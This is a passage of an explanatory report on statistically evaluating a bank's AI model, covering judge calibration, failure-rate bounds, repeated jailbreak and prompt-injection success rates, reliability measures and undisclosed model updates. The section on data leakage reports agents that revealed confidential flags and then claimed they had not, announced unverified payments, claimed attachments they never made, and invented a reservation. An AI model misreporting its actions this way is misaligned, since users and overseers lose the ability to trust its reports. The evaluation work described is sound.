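To estimate the two rates, the bank needs a calibration set, a sample of answers that both human experts and the judge have graded. Sensitivity is the share of human-approved answers that the judge accepted, and specificity is the share of human-rejected answers that it rejected. The experts should grade the answers before seeing the judge's verdicts. Wrong answers are scarce in a good system, so a random sample of 200 might contain only 17. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a small pilot, with about ten right and ten wrong answers, to work out how many more of each the experts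 should label. The bank could collect extra wrong answers from earlier versions of the assistant, but if those mistakes are cruder than the current ones, the judge will catch more of them and its specificity will look too high.

Both rates are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected figure. With *p* for the observed rate, *θ* for the corrected rate, *q*₁ for sensitivity and *q*₀ for specificity, the standard error is approximately

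√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

where *n* is the number of test answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the test, and the other two come from the judge.

Suppose the judge graded 1,000 answers and the experts labelled 50 wrong and 100 correct ones. If the bank ignored the judge's errors, it would report 94% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 92.5% to 95.5%. With Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the corrected interval runs from about 87% to 98%. Grading more answers with the same judge would narrow it only a little. More human labels would help, and labels on correct answers would help most here, because nearly all the answers are correct and a small change in the judge's sensitivity affects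 many of them. If sensitivity were 0.97 instead of 0.99, the corrected accuracy would rise from 91.5% to 94.7%.

When a judge is little better than a coin toss, its sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly one, so the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the estimates produce large swings in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting both rates with confidence intervals, and warns against using one calibration set for several models without justification. A judge may be more lenient towards one model's style than another's. If the bank's new version scores 94% and the old one 93%, a small difference in leniency could put the wrong one ahead.

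The agreed answers can be wrong too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. When the answer key was wrong, an agent that had solved a task and was confident about it looked overconfident. After the researchers restricted the test to verified tasks, almost all the agents appeared better at predicting their own failures. Reading the raw answers can expose other faults that no formula corrects. When NFHA manually checked results from its housing test, it found invented content and broken prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

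### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026, NIST published a draft on these problems, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at companies that develop, deploy or test AI. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

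When choosing a benchmark, evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that they should also document whether each benchmark measures this directly or is only a proxy. According to the draft, automated benchmarks are best suited to structured tasks with stable answers that a machine can check. They are less suited to subjective tasks and to tasks in which a person works with the system. Automated benchmarks therefore suit the bank's fee questions, at least until the price list changes, but are less suited to a conversation with a customer who has just lost her card.

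The draft says evaluators should make results comparable between models, keep conditions close to real use and control how much computation models use, since using more on each answer may raise a model's score. It treats the choice of whether to allow internet access as especially important because of the risk of contamination. Evaluators should also record their settings and check the test itself for bugs. Their reports should include confidence intervals or standard errors and limit claims to what the benchmark covers, and evaluators should consider publishing results for individual questions. The draft lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. The bank's statement "Answer accuracy was 94%" would fall short of the draft's recommendations because it gives no interval and no scope.

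The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective separate from accuracy. They wanted evaluators to run each task several times, vary the wording and report the worst outcomes alongside the average. NFHA and its co-signatories asked for explicit tests of discrimination and for benchmarks designed for fields such as lending and housing. For high-stakes uses, they also wanted human review, field tests, monitoring after launch and advice on what to do when evaluators find harm.

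The centre that drafted AI 800-2 is now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version by early December. NIST's list of the centre's news includes no final version, though the list may be incomplete, and the international network's July 2026 guide still links to the initial draft. A supplier that claims to follow AI 800-2 is therefore probably following a voluntary draft, and a buyer can reasonably ask which of the draft's practices the supplier applied.

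### When an imperfect test is good enough

The bank's project team could fairly reply that every test is a proxy and that the executives have to decide something. While they wait for a perfect measure, customers go on using a call centre whose own error rate perhaps nobody has measured. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, and the international network recommends them as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. If an assistant gets a third of simple fee questions wrong, the bank can reject it without first defining "reliable".

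A proxy can be more precise than the direct measurement. Human experts may have time to grade only 150 answers, while a judge can grade thousands, and Lee and colleagues identify conditions under which a corrected judge gives a more reliable estimate than the experts alone. The bank's judge is not accurate enough for this. If the experts had graded 150 randomly chosen answers, their margin of error would have been about 4.5 points either way, slightly narrower than the corrected interval, so the judge added work without improving precision.

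The team's reply holds only if someone has compared the proxy with the real outcome on a representative sample, and repeats the comparison when the system or its users change. It also weakens once people try to raise the score, because they may find ways that don't help customers. If a bank pays its supplier a bonus for reaching 95% on a known set of questions, the supplier will probably reach 95%, whether or not customers get better answers.

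The margin of error also has to be small enough for the decision. An interval from 87% to 98% is sufficient if the bank set a pass mark of 80% for a trial in which staff check every answer, but it is too wide to show whether the assistant meets a pass mark of 90%. The Princeton researchers similarly note that 90% accuracy may be adequate for an agent that assists a person and inadequate for one that works alone. The bank could use its 94% result to choose which of two assistants to test further, if the gap between them is wide, since a mistake at that stage would delay it by a few weeks. It would need better evidence to let the assistant answer overdraft questions unsupervised.

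## How many tests are needed to support a stated failure rate?

The number of tests a company needs depends mainly on how low a failure rate it wants to claim. The bank's guardrails missed four of 500 adversarial prompts, a miss rate of 0.8%, but another 500 prompts of the same kind might have produced one miss or eight. The bank can use the 500 results to estimate a range for the miss rate over all such prompts. The range is reliable only if the prompts are independent of one another and resemble those the assistant will receive in use.

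### What four misses in 500 can support

For four misses in 500, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.0%. If the true miss rate were 2.0%, a test of 500 prompts would produce four misses or fewer only about once in 40 times. If it were 0.2%, four misses or more would be equally unusual. The 95% means that if the bank repeated the test many times with new prompts, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. If the assistant received 10,000 such prompts a year, about 20 to 200 would get through at miss rates within this interval.

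Many evaluators use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here gives 0.02% to 1.6%. Both ends are too low. With no misses, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the guardrails never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated data in *Position*, a paper on small evaluations. With 100 questions, its supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, and consider the exact interval somewhat too wide. The Wilson interval for the bank is 0.3% to 2.0%, so using it instead of the exact interval makes little difference here.

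If the bank's policy required a miss rate below 1%, the observed 0.8% would not be enough to show compliance, because the interval extends to about 2%. At the same observed rate, the bank would need nearly 10,000 prompts to bring the upper end of the exact interval below 1%. A filter with a lower miss rate would need far fewer prompts, because its observed rate would be further below the limit.

### What a test with no failures can support

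Suppose the guardrails had blocked all 500 prompts. If each prompt has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance of a clean result in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes all n tests, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 500 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.6%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 29,956 tests without a failure would be enough to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. One failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 tests.

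| Rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Tests needed if one fails | Chance that a system with this rate passes 500 tests cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 | 95% |

Kaur concludes from this arithmetic that a clean result on an ordinary benchmark is real evidence about common failures, because a few hundred prompts are enough to test for harms that would occur once in a hundred attempts. Such a result is poor evidence about rare failures, since even the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

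Developers still report failure rates of zero without giving an upper bound. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports 0.0% of samples on one measure, and a study that found no instance of one kind of cheating in 2,800 runs. Even if those runs were independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 930.

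### Why 500 prompts may count for fewer

Testers often write a few dozen attack templates and then produce variants of each. Variants of the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If ten prompts use the trick of posing as a bank inspector and a filter recognises it, the filter will probably stop all ten, so the last nine add little information.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, a formula that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models:

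design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of variants per template. The intra-class correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the variation in results that lies between templates rather than within them. It is 0 if variants of a template give results no more alike than other prompts do, and 1 if they always give the same result.

If the bank's 500 prompts came from 50 templates with ten variants each, and the correlation was 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 500 prompts would then carry about as much information as 91 independent ones, and a confidence interval would be roughly 2.3 times as wide (the square root of 5.5). If all 500 had passed, the upper limit would rise from 0.6% to about 3.3%. These figures are approximate. Kaur advises against using 91 in the exact formula and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the miss rate differ between templates.

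The bank's logs would give some idea of the correlation, though four misses are too few for a precise estimate. If all four came from one template, that would suggest that the variants do behave alike and that the filter has one weakness to repair. Misses spread across four templates would suggest little correlation but four separate weaknesses.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on published benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. The questions therefore provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading benchmark, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%, so evaluators can't assume the same correction for every benchmark.

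Repeating a prompt does not increase the number of prompts tested either. If the bank sent each of 50 prompts ten times, it would learn more about those 50 prompts but nothing about any other prompt. A red-teamer who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has completed one trial by Kaur's count.

Evaluators also have to state what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. That supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of *prompts* that can draw a harmful response. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of *responses* that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

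### What a small miss rate becomes over many tries

An attacker can try again after a refusal. If each try has a 0.8% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. The uncertainty also grows, because the same calculation for the two ends of the bank's interval gives a range of about 20% to 87%.

Real tries are seldom independent, because some requests are much easier to get past a guardrail than others. Suppose that 4% of harmful requests succeed on one try in five and the rest never do, so the average success rate is still 0.8% per try. If an attacker picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times, the chance of success is only about 4%, because the other 96% of requests never succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats this case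 separately from one in which every try uses a new, randomly chosen request. The 55% chance of at least one success in 100 tries applies to the second case. For repeated tries at one request, 55% is an upper limit unless the attacker learns between tries, in which case the chance can be higher.

Published success rates for repeated attacks are well below what they would be if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8%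 for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, by which point independent attempts would have been almost certain to succeed. Anthropic has since replaced both models.

The formula tends to overstate the effect of repetition, but a test that tries each request once can badly understate it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful queries to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each query, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. The judge's mistakes also accumulate over many tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would report a success on 39.5% of requests after 50 tries, even if none had succeeded. The bank would do better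 to measure the success rate at one, ten and 100 tries than to calculate the last two rates from the first.

### A fixed list of questions and the wider population

Confidence intervals also depend on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all questions similar to them.

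If the bank's questions covered every fee on its price list in a standard wording, the bank might want benchmark accuracy. The only statistical uncertainty would come from the assistant sometimes answering the same question differently, and the bank could reduce this as far as it liked by repeating the questions. But customers phrase questions in countless other ways, so the claim that the assistant is 94% accurate for customers concerns generalized accuracy, and its interval must also allow for the choice of questions. In Miller's example, asking each question four times halves the variance, but repetition can remove at most two-thirds of it, and only more questions can reduce the rest.

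Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds that system *j* answers question *i* correctly are

log[*p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)] = *a*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ

where *a*ⱼ is the system's ability and *d*ᵢ the question's difficulty. The model assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates its spread from the data. According to NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of the publication, mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, with similar central estimates. Some pairs of systems differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a real lead on the test was not enough to establish a lead on similar questions.

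Mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about simple tables and a set of logic problems, but their results on the table problems varied more between problems and less between attempts at the same problem. If the bank's assistant gives the same wrong answers every time, someone can probably find and correct the pages behind them. Correcting pages will help less if the assistant makes occasional errors that could occur on any question.

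The narrower intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions about question difficulty. NIST says evaluators can check some of these assumptions, but a bank with two versions of one assistant has much less data for doing so than a study of 22 AI models. Generalized accuracy still doesn't cover kinds of question missing from the test.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Suppose the bank's previous filter missed nine of the 500 prompts and the new one misses four. If the bank ran both filters on the same prompts, it can compare them with McNemar's test, published in 1947, which ignores the prompts on which they agree. If the filters were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that caught any prompt on which they disagree.

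Suppose the new filter stopped five prompts that the old one missed and let through nothing new. If the two filters were equally good, the chance of a result this one-sided, in either direction, would be 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%. But the same totals could also arise if the new filter stopped all nine of the prompts the old one missed and let through four others. The new filter would then have done better on nine of the 13 prompts where the two differed, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time by chance. The first case is fairly good evidence of an improvement, while the second is weak evidence and also reveals four new weaknesses. A summary that gives only the two miss rates doesn't show which case occurred.

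Pairing makes better use of a limited number of tests because the difficulty that prompts pose for both versions cancels out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that a paired analysis typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. For a paired yes-or-no test run once, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which stayed reasonably accurate in all its simulations. The bank should report that interval for the difference between the filters and, for each filter, the number of prompts that only it missed.

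Comparing two failure rates can take more tests than showing that one rate is below a limit. Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts in each of two separate samples to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes only 299 tests with no failures.

### What sampling cannot settle

Researchers have found ways to estimate rare failure rates without running tens of thousands of tests. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it produced harmful answers more often, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could measure rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

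Reichherzer and colleagues studied failures that safety training had made rare. They reversed the effect of the training until failures were common, measured how quickly the failure rate changed, and extrapolated back to the trained model. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, the method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of directly measured values. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested estimators on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One estimator tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, which Parulekar and Liu suggest may be the safer error in an audit for catastrophic risk.

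The bank probably can't use these methods itself, because they require access to a model's internal activity or its full word probabilities, and the bank bought its model from another company. It could ask the developer for such estimates, but they wouldn't account for the bank's filters and documents. The methods can also miss forms of a failure that the altered model doesn't make more common. In a comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a reader imagines a model that might insult users with either of two words. If the altered model makes only one of them more likely, the estimate will leave out the other.

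Most of these estimates also concern inputs that the evaluator chose. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested a method that forecasts the worst failures in deployment from how close a model comes to failing in tests. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum show that such forecasts can be badly wrong when users send a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

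Kaur likewise argues that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless there is some reason to think that the test prompts resemble those in use. Willison (2026) applies this to 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts, which he says provide no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 1 in 2,000 on the attack success rate, but only for attacks like those tried.

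When a harm is too rare to test for at a feasible scale, Kaur recommends that evaluators say so and name the other evidence they rely on. The bank could cite a daily transfer cap enforced by the permission layer. The cap would limit the loss even from an attack unlike any of the 500 prompts.

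## What would show that a system is reliable in ordinary use?

A system is reliable in ordinary use if it keeps working when customers phrase a request differently, when the same request comes up again, and after the system or its customers have changed. It can fail in any of these ways even when nobody is attacking it. The bank's 94% accuracy came from one list of questions, asked once before launch, so it is weak evidence of how the system handles other wordings, repeated requests or later changes.

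*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by the Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft, proposes a fuller set of measurements. It draws four dimensions from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability. Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way each time it does a task. Robustness, which here excludes resistance to deliberate attacks, means that the agent copes with changes in wording, data formats and tools. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its results. Safety concerns how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows.

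Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys others had verified. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then tested the agents with five rewordings of each task, with altered data formats, and with tools that failed at random 20% of the time.

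### Inputs that the test set did not contain

To measure robustness to rewording, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, and cap the ratio at 1. If the bank's assistant scored 94% on its original questions and 85% on rewordings, the ratio would be 0.90. The models differed widely on this measure, and the newest were generally only modestly better. By contrast, most models scored near the maximum when data formats changed or tools broke down.

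The ratio can hide failures, because it would still be 1 if rewording made ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. A language model also wrote the rewordings, and real customers are probably less tidy. The bank could instead collect the different wordings pilot customers used to ask about each fee, and count how many fees the assistant gets right in every wording. It could do the same with translated questions, as long as a fluent speaker checks the answers. But translating English questions would still miss questions that only Portuguese-speaking customers ask, such as how much it costs to send money to Brazil.

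A test set supports a claim only about the population it represents. Suppose 80% of the bank's test questions concern fees, which the assistant gets right 96% of the time, and 20% concern disputed payments, which it gets right 86% of the time. The overall score is 94%. If real questions are split evenly between the two, the assistant will be right only 91% of the time. The bank can correct for this by reweighting the two scores to match real use, but only for the kinds of questions it has tested.

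*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that open conversation makes the problem harder. What a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's last reply and the interface, so past conversations alone aren't enough to establish what future ones will be like. If a new version of the bank's assistant asks more clarifying questions, customers will send messages that the old logs don't contain.

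Mukundan and colleagues accept that a percentage can be justified for a bounded workflow. Blocking a card through a form with fixed fields might qualify. For open conversation, they favour testing a range of plausible scenarios and making narrower claims that state which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions they cover. The bank might then claim that its assistant, using a named model version and the June price list, correctly answered 94% of a sample of English-language fee questions from pilot users of the app.

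Every forecast, including those the bank uses to approve loans, assumes that the future will resemble the past. That assumption is easier to defend for a one-line question about a fee than for a conversation of 20 messages. The bank can check it after launch by grading real conversations.

Long conversations need their own tests because early mistakes can carry over. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of an expert workshop, notes that agents accumulate information from earlier steps and can compound errors, and that methods for testing this over long periods remain largely unexplored. The bank could run a simple version of such a test by asking the assistant to block a card in the first message of one conversation and, in another, in the twentieth message, after discussing two other cards. Testers would then check which card it blocked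 each time.

Test sets also commonly lack cases with missing information. Mukundan and colleagues note that a system can do well on medical cases that include every relevant finding but fail to ask the right questions when a finding is missing. If every question in the bank's test can be answered from the bank's documents, the test doesn't check whether the assistant recognises when an answer is missing. Testers can check this by removing the page on overdraft fees and asking about those fees. The assistant should say it can't find the fee or pass the customer to staff.

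Tools can fail in more ways than the Princeton tests covered. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks in fields such as retail, car insurance and the internal IT desk of an online bank. Software checked the company's database after each attempt, so an agent couldn't pass by giving a plausible reply. Averaged across 14 models, about 80% of failures involved tools. The agents didn't recover from an error, an unmet condition or a search that found nothing, and sometimes carried on as if the action had succeeded.

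This is consistent with the high scores in the Princeton tests, which injected random faults that an agent can often get past by trying again. Trying again doesn't help when a tool rejects a request because the agent chose the wrong account. The bank should therefore test the assistant both with a card service that times out and with one that refuses the request for a reason the assistant has to understand.

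### The same request, many times

Even an identical request can produce different results. Researchers call the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of a task pass^*k*. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent,

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

If eight customers ask the bank's assistant the same question, the chance that all eight get the right answer is 0.94⁸, or about 61%. A similar-looking measure, pass@*k*, is the probability of at least one success in *k* runs, which here would be almost 100%. Customers usually get only one try, so a supplier's pass@8 figure doesn't show how reliable the product would be for them.

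The calculation assumes that the assistant is equally likely to fail on every question. Suppose instead that it answers the same 94% of questions correctly every time and always gets the other 6% wrong. Its accuracy and pass^8 are then both 94%. Most real systems fall between these extremes, so a system with an average of 94% could have a pass^8 anywhere from 61% to 94%. The bank would much rather have the second assistant because its failures are easier to find.

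Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency distinguishes the two cases. For each task, they calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and then average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over many runs, the assistant with fixed failures would score 1 and the one with random failures about 0.77. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

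Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of runs but completed only 17.6% of tasks all 20 times. The models were nine percentage points apart on single runs and 30 points apart on tasks completed every time. If runs were independent and all tasks equally hard, Claude Opus 5 would have completed only about 0.03% of tasks all 20 times (0.665²⁰), and Kimi-K3 even fewer, so both models' failures were evidently concentrated on some tasks.

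After twenty successes in twenty runs of one task, the formula for tests with no failures still puts the upper 95% limit on that task's failure rate at about 14%. The evidence is weaker for a single transfer procedure than for the whole set of tasks, so the bank should run its riskiest procedures many more times than its fee questions.

A buyer who compares only success rates can end up choosing the less repeatable model, and even three runs per task can reveal the difference. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 simulated aircraft emergencies, three times each. In 30.6% of model-task combinations, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Two models had almost the same success rate, 58.9% and 59.4%, but the first succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and the second on only 42.5%.

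A model's temperature controls the randomness in its choice of words, but setting it to zero doesn't guarantee the same outcome on every run. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever the model allowed it and still found different outcomes between runs, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in the calculations and the load on the provider's servers.

Repeated runs can help even where the bank has no agreed answers. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analysed 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. Where an agent usually called the same tools in the same order, 90.2% of results were correct, compared with 61.2% where the order was unstable. The bank could use unstable sequences to choose conversations for human review, but it couldn't assume that stable ones were correct, because an assistant that reads an outdated price list will give the same wrong fee every time.

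### Does greater capability bring reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task and vary in which one they use.

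Predictability improved unevenly. Recent models are better calibrated, so answers given with 80% confidence are right closer to 80% of the time. But an assistant that reports 94% confidence in every answer, and is right 94% of the time, is perfectly calibrated and gives the bank no way to tell which answers staff should check. Confidence helps staff choose only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The models' ability to separate the two in this way generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA.

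On safety, the newest models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the customer-service tasks, which is a concern for a bank. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, though they agree that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent. The results from Li and colleagues support this argument. Claude Opus 5 was both more capable and more consistent than Kimi-K3, but the gap in consistency could not have been predicted from the gap in single-run success. The Princeton findings are less certain as a general trend, because they come from two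 benchmarks with one agent design for each, and an LLM judge assessed safety.

NIST's draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton University researchers had asked for repeated runs. They also wanted evaluators to report how much results varied on each task and not to present a single run as proof of a reliable capability. Their comment relied on an earlier version of the study. Readers later found a mistake in how a preprint calculated consistency, so suppliers citing the study should use the published version.

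### Routine tasks that leak data

In 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of how agents handle confidential data when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 routine tasks, such as processing a refund, welcoming a new employee and booking a flight. The institutes tested three unnamed models, two closed and one open-weight. Each institute built its own test software and ran every task ten times with each model, making 720 runs between them. An LLM judge checked the record of each run against five to 15 specific criteria, some for correctness and some for safe handling of data.

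Agents met 74.2% to 93.5% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. But only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs met every criterion. The chances of failure add up across criteria, as they do across repeated runs. For example, an agent with a 94% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would meet all ten only 54% of the time.

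In one task, a customer asked about a delayed laptop and pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to disclose. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every correctness criterion in all ten attempts but had a safety failure in every attempt. The third model met all the safety criteria but slightly fewer correctness criteria, so a test of accuracy alone would have ranked it last.

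Baek and colleagues also found mismatches between what agents said and what they did. An agent handling a refund recognised that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, but then listed them in a message to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them. Another agent clicked a payment button, announced without checking that the payment had gone through, and added flights to a calendar using booking details it had never seen on the page. A third wrote that it had attached an employee handbook when it hadn't.

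The bank can guard against such errors by using software to check that every statement such as "I have blocked your card" matches a successful call to the card service. This would catch false claims about actions but not a wrong explanation of a fee.

The test was artificial in some ways. Simulated customers sometimes invented details, and an agent that couldn't open a booking site made up a reservation because it had concluded it was in a test. Agents could also look safe by failing early. In one group of South Korean runs, 19.1% of the safety criteria didn't apply because the agent never reached the relevant step. The LLM judge was less of a problem, since human reviewers who checked a sample of the runs agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in South Korea.

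The two institutes sometimes got quite different results from the same model and tasks. On the Singapore-designed tasks, one model met every criterion in 58.3% of runs with Singapore's software but only 35.0% with South Korea's. Because there were only 12 tasks and the models are unnamed, the bank can't use these rates to predict how often its own assistant will leak data. The results are still good evidence that agents can leak data in ordinary work, and that a result from a supplier's test software may not carry over to the bank's.

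### When the system or its customers change

A result can stop applying even if the bank changes nothing. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) describe how a provider can change a model's weights, safety filters or request routing without renaming the product or announcing the update. They reviewed the public documents of nine providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how to request a fixed one, and only two published a central list of the versions behind their general product names. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models. No provider published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers were getting the system the provider had evaluated.

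*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) suggests that such changes are common. The researchers queried 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and looked for shifts in the probabilities each model assigned to a single word or word fragment. They concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive, though they had no official record to check their detections against. The method is cheap and sensitive, but it can't show whether a change made any answer worse.

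The bank should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, but the provider's filters or routing may still change, and providers eventually retire old versions. The bank also needs a list of changes that trigger new tests. Mukundan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes require revalidation and who can suspend the system. The bank's list might look like this:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What the bank should do |
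|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Every earlier result | Repeat the full evaluation, including repeated runs |
| The bank edits the system prompt | Behaviour that seems unrelated to the edit | Rerun the fixed questions and the tests of card blocks and transfers |
| The bank changes a filter | Which requests the filter blocks | Retest ordinary requests and attacks |
| The price list changes | The agreed answers, as well as the assistant's | Correct the agreed answers, then rerun the fee questions |
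| A tool gets new functions or error messages | Recovery from errors | Retest the tool, including its failures |
| Customers arrive from a new country or channel | The match between test questions and real ones | Collect and grade new questions |

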